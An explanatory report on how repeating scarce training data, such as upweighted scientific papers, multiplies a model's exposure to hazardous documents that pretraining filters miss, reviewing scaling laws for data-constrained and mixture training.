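# Repeating training data and its effect on hazardous documents that filters miss

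## Why developers repeat text and how filtering enters the picture

Before training a large language model, developers select text that makes the model more capable and try to remove technical documents that could help someone cause serious harm. They also train on the best text several times, because there is not enough of it. This repetition can undermine the filtering, because no filter catches everything. When developers repeat a source, they also repeat any dangerous documents the filter missed.

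Suppose a developer has a corpus of one million scientific papers, 1,000 of which contain hazardous material. A filter removes 900 of these and misses 100. The developer then trains a model on the filtered corpus ten times. The model processes a hazardous paper 1,000 times (100 papers, ten times each), the same number as if the developer had skipped the filter and trained on the corpus once.

The count alone does not show whether repetition makes the hundred missed papers matter more. A model has less to learn from ten passes over one paper than from one pass over ten different papers. And if the developer was going to make ten passes anyway, the filter still cuts the model's exposure by nine tenths.

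### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

Models process text as tokens, short strings that are often a word or a piece of one. In *Will we run out of data?*, a study of how long the supply of human writing can last, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that a token corresponds to about 0.8 English words. An 8,000-word paper is therefore about 10,000 tokens, and a million such papers are about 10 billion.

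In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model gets a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the loss. Researchers usually evaluate the model on held-out text, which it did not train on, because a model can also lower its loss on the training text by storing that text.

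Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the standard formula, the Chinchilla law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. E is the minimum loss, which remains because the next word of a text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the last is the loss added by having too little text. Only more tokens shrink the last term, and the law assumes that every token is new.

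When developers repeat text, they need two numbers to describe the training data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses U for the number of unique tokens and D for the total number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. An epoch is one complete pass over the dataset, so D equals U times the number of epochs.

The same calculation works for one source inside a larger mixture. If the developer gives a source a share h of all training tokens (its mixture weight), each of its unique tokens appears r = hD/U times. Suppose the million papers go into a run of 10 trillion tokens. One pass over their 10 billion tokens would fill 0.1 percent of the run. A developer who wants a model that is better at science might give them 1 percent, which is 100 billion tokens, or ten passes. This is called upweighting. The developer need not choose the number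 of passes directly, because the share determines it. A repetition count of r = 1 means no repetition. Some researchers count only the extra passes, r − 1, so they call four epochs three repetitions.

The mixture can also change during training. Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the parameters. Many also give selected sources more weight during this stage, which is called annealing or mid-training, though usage varies. Lovelace and colleagues cite mid-training on specialised corpora, strict quality filtering and the upweighting of curated subsets as signs that data has replaced compute as the bottleneck. If a small scientific corpus is repeated, many of the repeats could well occur at this stage.

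### The supply of text

Computing power has been growing much faster than text. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Web text grows by about 3 percent a year according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), and Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 0 to 10 percent. Most training sets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web, which holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion sampled pages a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). That works out at 12 to 20 percent a year, still far slower than the growth in compute.

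However, demand for text can grow more slowly than compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that a given amount of compute produces the best model at around 20 tokens per parameter. Setting N = D/20 makes the compute 6D²/20, so the optimal amount of text rises with the square root of compute. Five times the compute calls for about 2.2 times the text.

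Training sets have grown somewhat faster than that. Villalobos and colleagues measured 2.4-fold growth a year up to 2024. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the annual rate at 2.7-fold for frontier models, and Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes puts it at 3.7-fold for language models in general. The table on that page lists 0.37 trillion tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, 15 trillion for Llama 3 in April 2024, and 30 trillion for Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025. It also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, more than six times the entry for the smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. That entry should not carry much weight unless it is confirmed.

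Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion, by 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and divided by four bytes per token. The central values give about 440 trillion tokens, but the median estimate is a little higher because the paper treats each factor as a range of possible values. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens.

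Much of the web is of little use for training, so the researchers assumed that developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of it (after removing duplicates) without significant harm to performance. They then scaled the remainder up by as much as five times, because a developer can train on the same text more than once. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the summary that accompanied a rewritten version of the paper, calls the result the effective stock and estimates it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes several rounds of repetition, so the amount of unique text behind it is a good deal smaller, although people often quote it as the amount of text in existence.

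The first version of the paper, in 2022, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the stock of such text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The forecast of demand held up well, since Llama 3 passed 10 trillion tokens in April 2024, but the estimate of supply was too low. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages can outperform curated collections, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and that models tolerate several epochs, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The 2024 version moved the median date to 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032.

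That version also had a scenario in which developers overtrain heavily, using far more tokens per parameter than is efficient for training so that the finished model is cheaper to run. At 100 times the efficient ratio, they would have exhausted the stock of 300 trillion tokens by 2025. The largest credible entries in Epoch AI's table for that year are around 30 trillion tokens, so the scenario did not come true, at least for the models listed.

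*AI in 2030* gives the most recent estimate of the stock, between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, and projects that frontier training runs could use all of it before 2030 on current trends. A rough calculation supports this, since a training set that started at Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 and grew 2.7-fold a year would reach 300 trillion around the middle of 2027. Outsiders may not notice when the stock runs out, because some leading developers don't disclose the size of their datasets. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, models can generate synthetic text, and training for reasoning needs comparatively little human writing.

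Developers will probably run short of scientific text sooner than the general forecast suggests, because good papers can run out long before web pages do. Lovelace and colleagues point out that specialised datasets, such as those for mathematics or code, are often orders of magnitude smaller than what a compute budget could absorb. In an early case, Meta trained Galactica, its 2022 model for science, for 4.25 epochs on a dataset of only about 110 billion tokens. This was unusual at the time, as Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues note in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Most large language models before then had trained for a single epoch, and some researchers argued against reusing data at all. Their finding that repeating data for up to four epochs was almost as good as using new data did much to change that.

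### Two filters on one corpus

Developers apply two kinds of filter to this text. A quality filter selects text for its value to general capability. There is no agreed measure of quality, but as a working definition, Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another if training on it gives a better model at a similar size. A hazard filter is a classifier or word list that removes text on a dangerous subject, whatever its quality.

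The quality filter is a large part of why developers repeat text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment by Marion and colleagues, who took a portion of Common Crawl that ordinary cleaning had already cut to a fifth of its size. They got the best model by discarding half of what remained, leaving a tenth of the original. Villalobos and colleagues add that using the rest seemed to bring no benefit over repeating the best tenth. If that ratio held for all of Common Crawl, the best tenth would be 13 trillion tokens, and a training run of 36 trillion would have to go through it almost three times. This is only an illustration, because real developers have other sources, but it shows how a strict filter combined with a large compute budget leads to repetition. Developers with fairly clean text may be able to relax the filter and repeat less, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering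 helps mainly when the dataset is noisy.

Hazard filters make two kinds of mistake. The table fills in the counts for the million papers.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous papers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless papers | 1,100 | 997,900 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, here 900 out of 2,000, or 45 percent. The 100 hazardous papers that stay in the corpus are called residual documents.

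A developer can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. Most classifiers give each document a score, and the developer chooses the cutoff. A stricter cutoff might catch 990 of the hazardous papers but also remove 20,000 harmless ones. Residual documents would fall from 100 to 10, precision would drop below 5 percent, and the corpus would lose 2 percent of its harmless papers. Those losses would probably be concentrated in the fields closest to the dangerous subject, which may be the ones a developer of a scientific model most wants to keep.

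Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. A reviewer can estimate precision by reading a sample of the removed papers, but estimating recall requires finding the hazardous papers the filter missed. At the rate in the table, a reviewer reading the remaining papers at random would find about one in every 10,000.

The quality filter does little to remove hazardous papers, because it selects for clear, informative technical writing and a paper on a dangerous subject can fit that description. Such a paper would probably pass and end up in the part of the data that developers like to repeat. The filter also discards weaker text, which raises the paper's share of the remaining data even before any repetition.

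How much the developer in the example should worry about the hundred papers depends on three things. The first is how much repetition improves the model, because a developer who gains almost nothing from a tenth pass has little reason to make one. The second is what repetition makes a model retain, which could be the wording of a passage or knowledge that the model can apply to a new question. The third is whether findings on either point apply to residual documents, since experiments on whole datasets may reveal little about a few papers scattered among a million harmless ones.

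## What a repeated token is worth when the whole dataset is repeated

The value of repetition is easiest to measure when a developer trains on a whole dataset several times. Such measurements usually start from the Chinchilla law, which adds a loss for limited model size (A/N^α) and a loss for limited text (B/D^β) to the minimum loss, E. Muennighoff and colleagues applied it to C4, a filtered crawl of the web, with E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and both exponents at 0.353. For a model with 8.7 billion parameters and 178 billion new tokens, these constants give a loss of about 2.19, of which limited model size and limited text account for 0.16 each. Even unlimited new text would lower this model's loss by only about 7 percent, so a small difference in loss can represent a lot of data.

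### The effective-data formula

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs to measure how well repeated tokens substitute for new ones. In one set of experiments, they fixed the model and the total number of tokens and varied only how many tokens were unique. The 8.7-billion-parameter model's final loss was only 0.5 percent higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. By the Chinchilla law, cutting the 178 billion new tokens to 150 billion would raise the loss by roughly the same amount. On 19 language tasks, smaller models' scores showed no significant difference up to about four epochs, then began to drop.

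The formula that summarises these results assumes that each pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. The first pass is worth U tokens, the second (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. After r passes, the effective data (the amount of new text that would lower the loss as much) is

D′ = U[1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(r−1)]

The terms after the first form a geometric series. Their sum is R*[1 − (1 − δ)^(r−1)], where R* = (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*), which gives the published form:

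D′ = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−(r−1)/R*))]

Replacing D with D′ in the Chinchilla law then gives the predicted loss. A fit to 182 of the runs gave an R* of 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. The table applies the formula, with R* rounded to 15, to a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

| Passes (r) | Tokens processed (billions) | Effective data (billions) | Added by the last pass (billions) |
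|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 372 | 85 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 777 | 57 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 | 38 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,489 | 8 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,600 | 0 |

A tenth pass is still worth more than half as much as the same amount of new text, so a developer with spare compute and no new text left would have good reason to make it. Over sixteen passes, the fifteen repeats are worth on average 63 percent as much as new text. Returns fade quickly after that, and no number of passes can be worth more than 1,600 billion new tokens.

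The formula also discounts parameters beyond the efficient ratio of one for every 20 tokens. Their value falls exponentially, like that of repeated tokens, but faster (their constant is 5.3). This discount affects the 8.7-billion-parameter model because 44 billion tokens support only about 2.2 billion parameters. The discount on repeated data alone would raise the model's predicted loss by 0.2 percent. Adding the discount on parameters brings the increase to about 0.7 percent, slightly more than the 0.5 percent in the experiment. Most of the predicted increase therefore comes from the model being too large for its data, and the discount for this is the weakest part of the formula.

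### When another pass makes the model worse

Effective data grows with every pass, however slowly, so under this formula the loss can level off but never rise. Real models, however, get worse if they train on the same text too many times. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in runs of 44 epochs, for example. In some of their smaller experiments, the loss rose at around 200 epochs and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. They left most such runs out of the fit because they expected better regularization (measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely) to prevent the rise.

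*Pre-training under infinite compute* confirmed the problem on 200 million tokens of web text. A model with 300 million parameters eventually got worse with more epochs. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each.

Lovelace and colleagues built a law that includes this rise. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, another filtered web crawl, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new. The actual loss was higher than the prediction, and the gap grew faster than the number of extra passes. It was also wider for larger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest formula for the gap has one free parameter, P:

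L = E + A/N^α + B/(Ur)^β + P(r − 1)N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, and the fourth adds a penalty for overfitting that depends on the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. The fitted value of P was 0.023, so four passes add about 0.003 to the loss of a model with one parameter for every 20 unique tokens, but about 0.07 if there is one parameter for every unique token.

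With the published constants, a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens would have the following losses. The terms that don't depend on the data add up to 2.49 in every row.

| Passes (r) | Loss from limited text | Overfitting penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 3.36 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 3.36 |

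Training this model for sixteen passes takes four times as much compute as training it for four, and the result is no better. The one-parameter formula is an approximation. It gives a penalty of 0.20 at eight passes, while a four-parameter version, in which each additional pass does more damage than the last, gives 0.135. The one-parameter formula still accounts for 95 percent of the variance in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data formula after refitting to the same runs.

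In that refit, R* was 7.8, about half the original value. For the 100-billion-token dataset, four passes would then be worth 349 billion new tokens instead of 372 billion, and sixteen passes would be worth 763 billion instead of 1,048 billion. The advice that four epochs are nearly as good as new data is thus fairly safe for ordinary web text, but the value of a tenth or sixteenth pass is much less certain.

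The penalty also varies between studies. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to the 2023 C4 runs, they got a P of 0.0029, an eighth of its value on their own FineWeb runs. This difference affects the best number of epochs. For a model with 146 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss at 59 epochs, but with the constants from the FineWeb runs, the formula gives a minimum at about nine. The two groups used different model designs, datasets and training settings, and it isn't clear which of these matters most. Text quality may matter little, since rerunning the FineWeb study on FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered educational subset, changed P by only 5 percent.

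The formulas also don't give a reliable answer for large models. For a model with 5 billion parameters and 100 billion unique tokens, well outside the range of the experiments, the best number of passes is about 12 according to the one-parameter formula and about four according to the four-parameter formula. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their exponents hold at the scale of frontier models.

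### Larger models or more passes

A developer with a fixed dataset and more compute can enlarge the model or train it for longer. Based on their respective laws, Muennighoff and colleagues recommend putting most of the extra compute into more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and, past a certain budget, fewer epochs than before.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this by working out the best configuration under each law and training a model with it, using the four-parameter version of their own law. The table gives each model's number of parameters, number of passes and perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

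| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Chinchilla law | Effective data | Overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 280M, 12 passes: 25.31 | 500M, 7 passes: 23.91 | 700M, 5 passes: 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 passes: 18.95 | 550M, 6 passes: 18.65 | 700M, 5 passes: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 passes: 20.44 | 950M, 7 passes: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 17.73 |

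The last two rows use the same amount of text, but the last has twice the compute. A developer who followed either of the older laws would have used the extra compute to train a worse model. The extra compute was useful only in the configuration with three passes.

The results on downstream tasks are weaker evidence because the averages are noisy. The penalty law's configurations had the best average on 19 tasks in all three tests. But the one in the middle row scored 1.30 bits per byte (lower is better) in its first run and 1.36 in a second, which is no better than the 1.35 and 1.36 of the configurations it was compared with. Its perplexity hardly changed, at 18.48 and 18.52.

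Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the original Chinchilla terms. The 2023 study fitted these to data points that Hoffmann and colleagues had published for C4, not to its own training runs, and differences in tokenization and training code can make such constants misleading elsewhere. The constants explain only 71 percent of the variance in the 2023 study's single-epoch runs, where repetition plays no part. Fitting them directly to those runs raises this to 99 percent. It also removes the discount on excess parameters almost entirely, as the discount's constant rises from 5.3 to about 3,300. The 2023 formula then also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

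This is a convincing account of why the formulas differ, but one direct test still points the other way. Using 25 billion unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues compared the model that was optimal under their law with the one that was optimal under the Chinchilla law. Their model had 27 percent fewer parameters, was trained for more epochs and reached a lower loss. The test covered only one pair of models, but it used 50 times as much unique text as the largest test in the table. Because P varies so much from one setup to another, the better choice could well depend on the training settings as much as on the amount of data.

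### Training methods that tolerate more passes

Weight decay is the best-studied way to make repetition less harmful. At each training step, it shrinks every parameter towards zero by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a coefficient, λ. Developers usually set λ to 0.1. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it to 1.0, P fell by about 70 percent, from 0.023 to 0.007.

The size of the effect makes sense given how often training reinforces different patterns. In these experiments, one pass over 200 million tokens takes about 3,000 steps. At the peak learning rate, the standard weight decay setting would erase about 6 percent of a parameter's value over that time if nothing renewed it, and the stronger setting would erase about 46 percent. Training reinforces a pattern found throughout the dataset at nearly every step, but it reinforces a detail found in only one passage once per pass,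 so the detail fades in between. Strong decay should therefore weaken what the model has learned from individual passages more than what it learned about the language in general, but the study measured only the overall loss and did not test this directly.

However, with stronger decay (λ = 1.0), models did worse at every compute budget when they saw the data only once, and the fitted minimum loss, E, rose from 1.84 to 2.05. Stronger decay therefore helps only when there is enough repetition for the smaller penalty to make up for this. According to the law, with 250 million unique tokens, it starts to help at about 3.2 × 10^18 operations. At three times that budget, the best model with standard decay had 3 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 23.13 after two passes. The best model with strong decay had 1 billion parameters and reached 20.34 after six passes. Raising λ further to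 3.0 cut P to a twenty-ninth of its original value but raised E to 2.79, so it helped only when data was very scarce.

Better regularization can thus give developers a reason to repeat their data more, though there seem to be limits. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together on 200 million tokens. The best weight decay was between 0.8 and 3.2, up to about 30 times the usual value. With the tuned settings, loss kept falling as models grew, but the best number of epochs was only 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

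Training several models on the same data and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach a loss of 3.27, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. The models in the best ensembles were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model, so each was more overfitted. Averaging presumably cancels some of their separate errors. When the researchers continued training existing models on mathematical text, an ensemble that repeated 4 billion tokens did better than standard training on the full 73 billion. A developer with a small specialised corpus therefore has a strong incentive to repeat it.

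Diffusion language models reportedly benefit from far more repetition than ordinary models. An ordinary model predicts each token from the ones before it, while a masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model has different predictions to make from the same passage. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, fitted a law to more than 20,000 training runs and found that the loss of these models also falls and then rises with repetition. The turning point comes later with more unique data and earlier with larger models. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion unique tokens, the predicted turning point is about 1,100 epochs.

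That number is too uncertain to plan around because it is a large extrapolation, and Ni and colleagues warn that their fitted curves tend to overestimate the best number of epochs. Diffusion models also learn less from the first pass over the data. When nothing repeats, they need two to five times as much data as ordinary models for the same compute.

Much of diffusion models' apparent advantage under repetition may come from a weak comparison. Earlier studies set weight decay (λ) to 0.1 for both diffusion and ordinary models. With that setting, Xu and colleagues got a loss of 3.88 for an ordinary model with 257 million parameters, trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens, and 3.60 for a diffusion model. Strong weight decay lowered these losses to 3.42 and 3.48, which eliminated the diffusion model's large measured advantage. This doesn't show that the ordinary model was better, because the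 figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss.

The same caution applies to data augmentation, which alters the training text a little on each pass. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Without augmentation, the model reached its lowest loss, 4.015, at epoch 16, and its loss then rose steadily. Replacing 15 percent of the input tokens with random ones, while still training the model to predict the original text, lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to epoch 28. Training on half the passages in reverse gave a minimum of 3.910 at epoch 32. The best combination, which also trained the model to predict tokens further ahead, reached 3.805. Some changes didn't help, such as choosing the token to predict from the next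 five with equal probability.

All these runs used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual setting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, 0.8 worked best for a model of the same size. The gains would probably be smaller with stronger decay. Xu and colleagues tested a related method with strong weight decay, adding a second loss on text with some input tokens masked. This lowered the loss by 0.006 for their smallest model and about 0.03 for their largest two. They estimate that the improvement is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique data. Developers can also rewrite a corpus for different genres and audiences, as *Reformulation for Pretraining Data Augmentation* proposes, instead of repeating it word for word.

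### What the average loss leaves out

All these laws predict average loss on held-out text, which a few documents barely affect. Lovelace and colleagues measured loss on 1,000 documents, using at most the first 512 tokens of each. Suppose a developer drew a validation set of that size from the filtered corpus of scientific papers in the earlier example, where about one paper in 10,000 is hazardous. There would be a 90 percent chance that the set contained no hazardous papers. If it contained one, and the model went from average performance on that paper to predicting every token perfectly, the overall loss would fall by about a tenth of a percent. The model would also not have trained on any of the validation papers, so its loss on them would not measure how much it had retained from the hazardous papers in its training data.

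Two models with nearly the same average loss can also differ a great deal on particular passages. Xu and colleagues compared their largest model with and without the masked-input loss, token by token. The average difference was only about 0.03, but for 6.6 percent of tokens the loss was lower by at least 1, which means the model gave the right token at least 2.7 times the probability. For another 5.4 percent, the loss was higher by at least 1.

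Benchmarks can also miss what a model learns from individual documents. Muennighoff and colleagues found that removing duplicated text did not improve scores on their language tasks, but they noted that it may still reduce memorization, which those tasks did not measure. They also found that four epochs do almost no harm to average performance, but the model could still learn one rare paper much better on the fourth pass than on the first.

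## Repeating one scarce source inside a larger mixture

A developer who upweights scientific papers repeats only the papers, and most of the run is still web text that the model trains on once. Results from experiments that repeated the whole dataset therefore don't carry over directly.

A training run makes r = hD/U passes over a source, where h is the source's share of the run, D is the total number of training tokens, and U is the number of unique tokens in the source. If a developer draws 8 percent of a 10-trillion-token run from a corpus of 100 billion unique tokens, that is 800 billion tokens, or eight passes. The other 9.2 trillion tokens can all be new.

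If the developer instead repeated everything eight times, the run would contain 1.25 trillion unique tokens. In both cases, the model processes about 1.25 trillion tokens between repeats of a paper. In the mixture, 92 percent of those tokens are new text, whereas none are new after the first pass when the whole dataset repeats.

Under this formula, a constant share also gives more passes as runs get longer. At 8 percent of a 40-trillion-token run, the same corpus would get 32 passes, and the developer would have to cut its share to 2 percent to stay at eight. If the share changes during training, the passes from each stage add up. For example, giving the papers 8 percent of the first 9 trillion tokens and 30 percent of the last trillion results in 7.2 + 3 = 10.2 passes.

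### How many passes help

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied this case with more than 2,000 training runs. They mixed a small target source with web text that never repeated, varied the target's share, and measured the loss on held-out target text. The models had 101 million to 805 million parameters. The targets included web pages in German, French and Swahili, mathematical text, Wikipedia and scientific papers.

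When the source was small and its share was large, the loss on the target fell and then rose. The best number of passes grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, well above the four that developers often treat as a limit. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the web text, which acts as a regularizer. Training on passages the model has never seen keeps it from overfitting to the details of the repeated ones.

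Their scaling law expresses this by counting the two kinds of text separately. The total effective data is

D_eff = (1 − h)D + τD_T

The first term is the web text, and every token of it counts in full. D_T is the effective data of the target source, which levels off with repetition as in the formula for whole datasets, and τ is the value of a target token relative to a web token. The predicted loss on the target is then

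L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

The last term is a penalty that grows with the target's share. Raising the share adds passes over the target, each worth less than the one before. It also reduces the amount of new web text and increases the penalty. The best share is where these effects balance.

Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of each set of runs and used it to predict the second half. It explained 95 percent of the weighted variance in loss for German and 80 percent for the mixtures with Wikipedia and scientific papers. A formula that treated all tokens as one pool did worse than guessing the average loss. The law is less precise for choosing a mixture. In the median case, the best mixture would have reached the same loss with 26 percent fewer training tokens than the mixture chosen using the law.

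The runs with scientific papers are the closest to the case of interest here. They trained models with 101 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of Wikipedia, web text and peS2o, a corpus of papers from the Semantic Scholar search engine. The law fitted to the German runs gave 17 passes for the papers and 35 for Wikipedia, which was a fifth the size of the papers corpus. A mixture with these numbers of passes beat the best one the researchers had found by repeating both sources equally.

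The optimal number of passes was higher for smaller corpora. It reached about 30 with a fifth of the usual data and stayed below seven with five times the usual data. The second figure may understate how much repetition a larger corpus can take, because the researchers only tested shares up to 60 percent. At that share, a 30-billion-token run makes only six passes over 3 billion unique tokens.

All these optima minimize loss on the repeated source. A developer who also cares about performance on other data would probably repeat the source fewer times, because it takes up training tokens that could go to that data. With 50 million tokens of German, the smallest model averaged 43.7 percent on seven English benchmarks when trained with the share of German that minimized German loss. With a billion tokens, that share was larger and the English average was 39.7 percent.

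### Differences between subjects

The best number of passes also depends on the subject. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with one of four specialised sources and repeated the source one to seven times. Loss on held-out mathematics was lowest at about five or six passes. The best number was four or five for code, and three or four for both Wikipedia and medical text.

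To find out what drives these differences, Li and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses in each setting and took its lowest point as the best number of passes. That number correlated at −0.944 with the lowest loss the model reached on the source. Sources that are easier to predict, such as mathematics, therefore tolerate more repetition. The correlation was 0.40 with model size and only 0.018 with the amount of unique text.

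The correlation of −0.944 probably comes mostly from differences between four sources, because settings that use the same source have similar losses. Using it to predict the best number of passes for another source, such as chemistry papers, would therefore be risky. Medical text and Wikipedia tolerated the least repetition, and medical text is the closest of the four to the scientific material that hazard filters deal with.

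In a separate test, Li and colleagues measured how well repeated text replaces new text. They held a source's share of the mixture constant and used more passes to make up for having fewer unique tokens. For mathematics, four passes over a quarter of the text were almost as good as one pass over all of it. For Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply beyond two passes. This is compatible with a best count of three or four passes, because a developer who has no more Wikipedia articles still gains from a third pass, but would gain much more from new articles. Mathematics might tolerate repetition better because a method of solving equations applies to many problems, whereas facts about one subject seldom help a model predict an article about another.

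It isn't clear why these optima are so much lower than the 15 to 20 passes in the other study. One likely reason is that the sources were larger relative to the run. The unique text in each of Li and colleagues' sources made up 2.5 to 10 percent of the run. At 10 percent, five passes take up half the run, so another pass displaces a lot of web text. In the German experiments, the smallest source was at most about half a percent of a full run. The papers in the 10-trillion-token example fall in between, at 1 percent. However, Li and colleagues found almost the same optimum at 2.5 percent as at 10 percent, so relative size may not be the whole explanation.

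### Larger models and longer runs

The two studies also report different effects of model size because they differ in how much text larger models get. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models do best with fewer passes, while Li and colleagues found that they do best with slightly more. If a small and a large model train on the same number of tokens, the large one has fewer tokens per parameter and overfits sooner. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the model, the best number of passes rises slightly. Li and colleagues ran both comparisons and got both results.

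In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) compared models of five sizes, each trained on about 3.7 billion tokens that mixed web text with 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia articles. The best number of passes over the articles fell from about 24 for a model with 30 million parameters to about five for models with 757 million and 1.17 billion. The smallest model had about 125 tokens per parameter and the largest had about three.

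The German experiments are consistent with this after accounting for run length. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. For the smallest German source, 50 million tokens, the best share was 9.5 percent for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9 percent for the 539-million-parameter model. If those shares apply to the end of each run, the smaller model made about 19 passes over the source and the larger made about 20. The larger model needed a much smaller share only because its run was more than five times as long.

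Li and colleagues explain the two trends with a simplified mathematical model in which a learner estimates many separate facts from noisy examples. A few of the facts are common, and most are rare. Each pass over the data brings the learner closer to the facts but also makes it fit the noise. A larger learner can store rarer facts, but without more data it has few examples of them and starts to fit noise earlier. If the data grows with the learner, the learner can make more passes before the harm from fitting noise outweighs what it gains. The same reasoning predicts that less noisy sources can usefully be repeated more times, which fits the pattern across subjects if low loss indicates low noise.

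Frontier developers increase both model size and training text, so the comparison at constant tokens per parameter is more relevant to them. It means they can keep repeating data as their models grow. But the best number of passes rises much more slowly than the length of the run. If a run became ten times longer and the best number of passes rose from five to six, a fixed corpus's share of the training mixture would have to fall to about an eighth of its previous value.

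Both groups kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, while developers usually lower it towards the end of training, so their optima are probably too high for ordinary training runs. When Li and colleagues tried different schedules, they found that the earlier the learning rate began to fall, the fewer passes it took for the loss to start rising. They suggest that a model fits repeated passages more closely when the learning rate is low. A developer who saves the best sources for the final stage would be making many of the repeats while the learning rate is low.

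### Why small test runs give the wrong mixture

Developers usually choose a mixture by running smaller experiments first, but these can be badly misleading when a source is scarce. A short run that includes the whole source repeats it far less than the full run will. Zhou and colleagues call this a repetition mismatch.

In the experiment with the 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best mixture for the full run was 85 percent web text and 15 percent Wikipedia articles. In a test run with a sixteenth of the tokens, the best mixture contained no web text. That is reasonable for the test run, which could go through the articles only twice, but the same mixture in the full run would require 32 passes.

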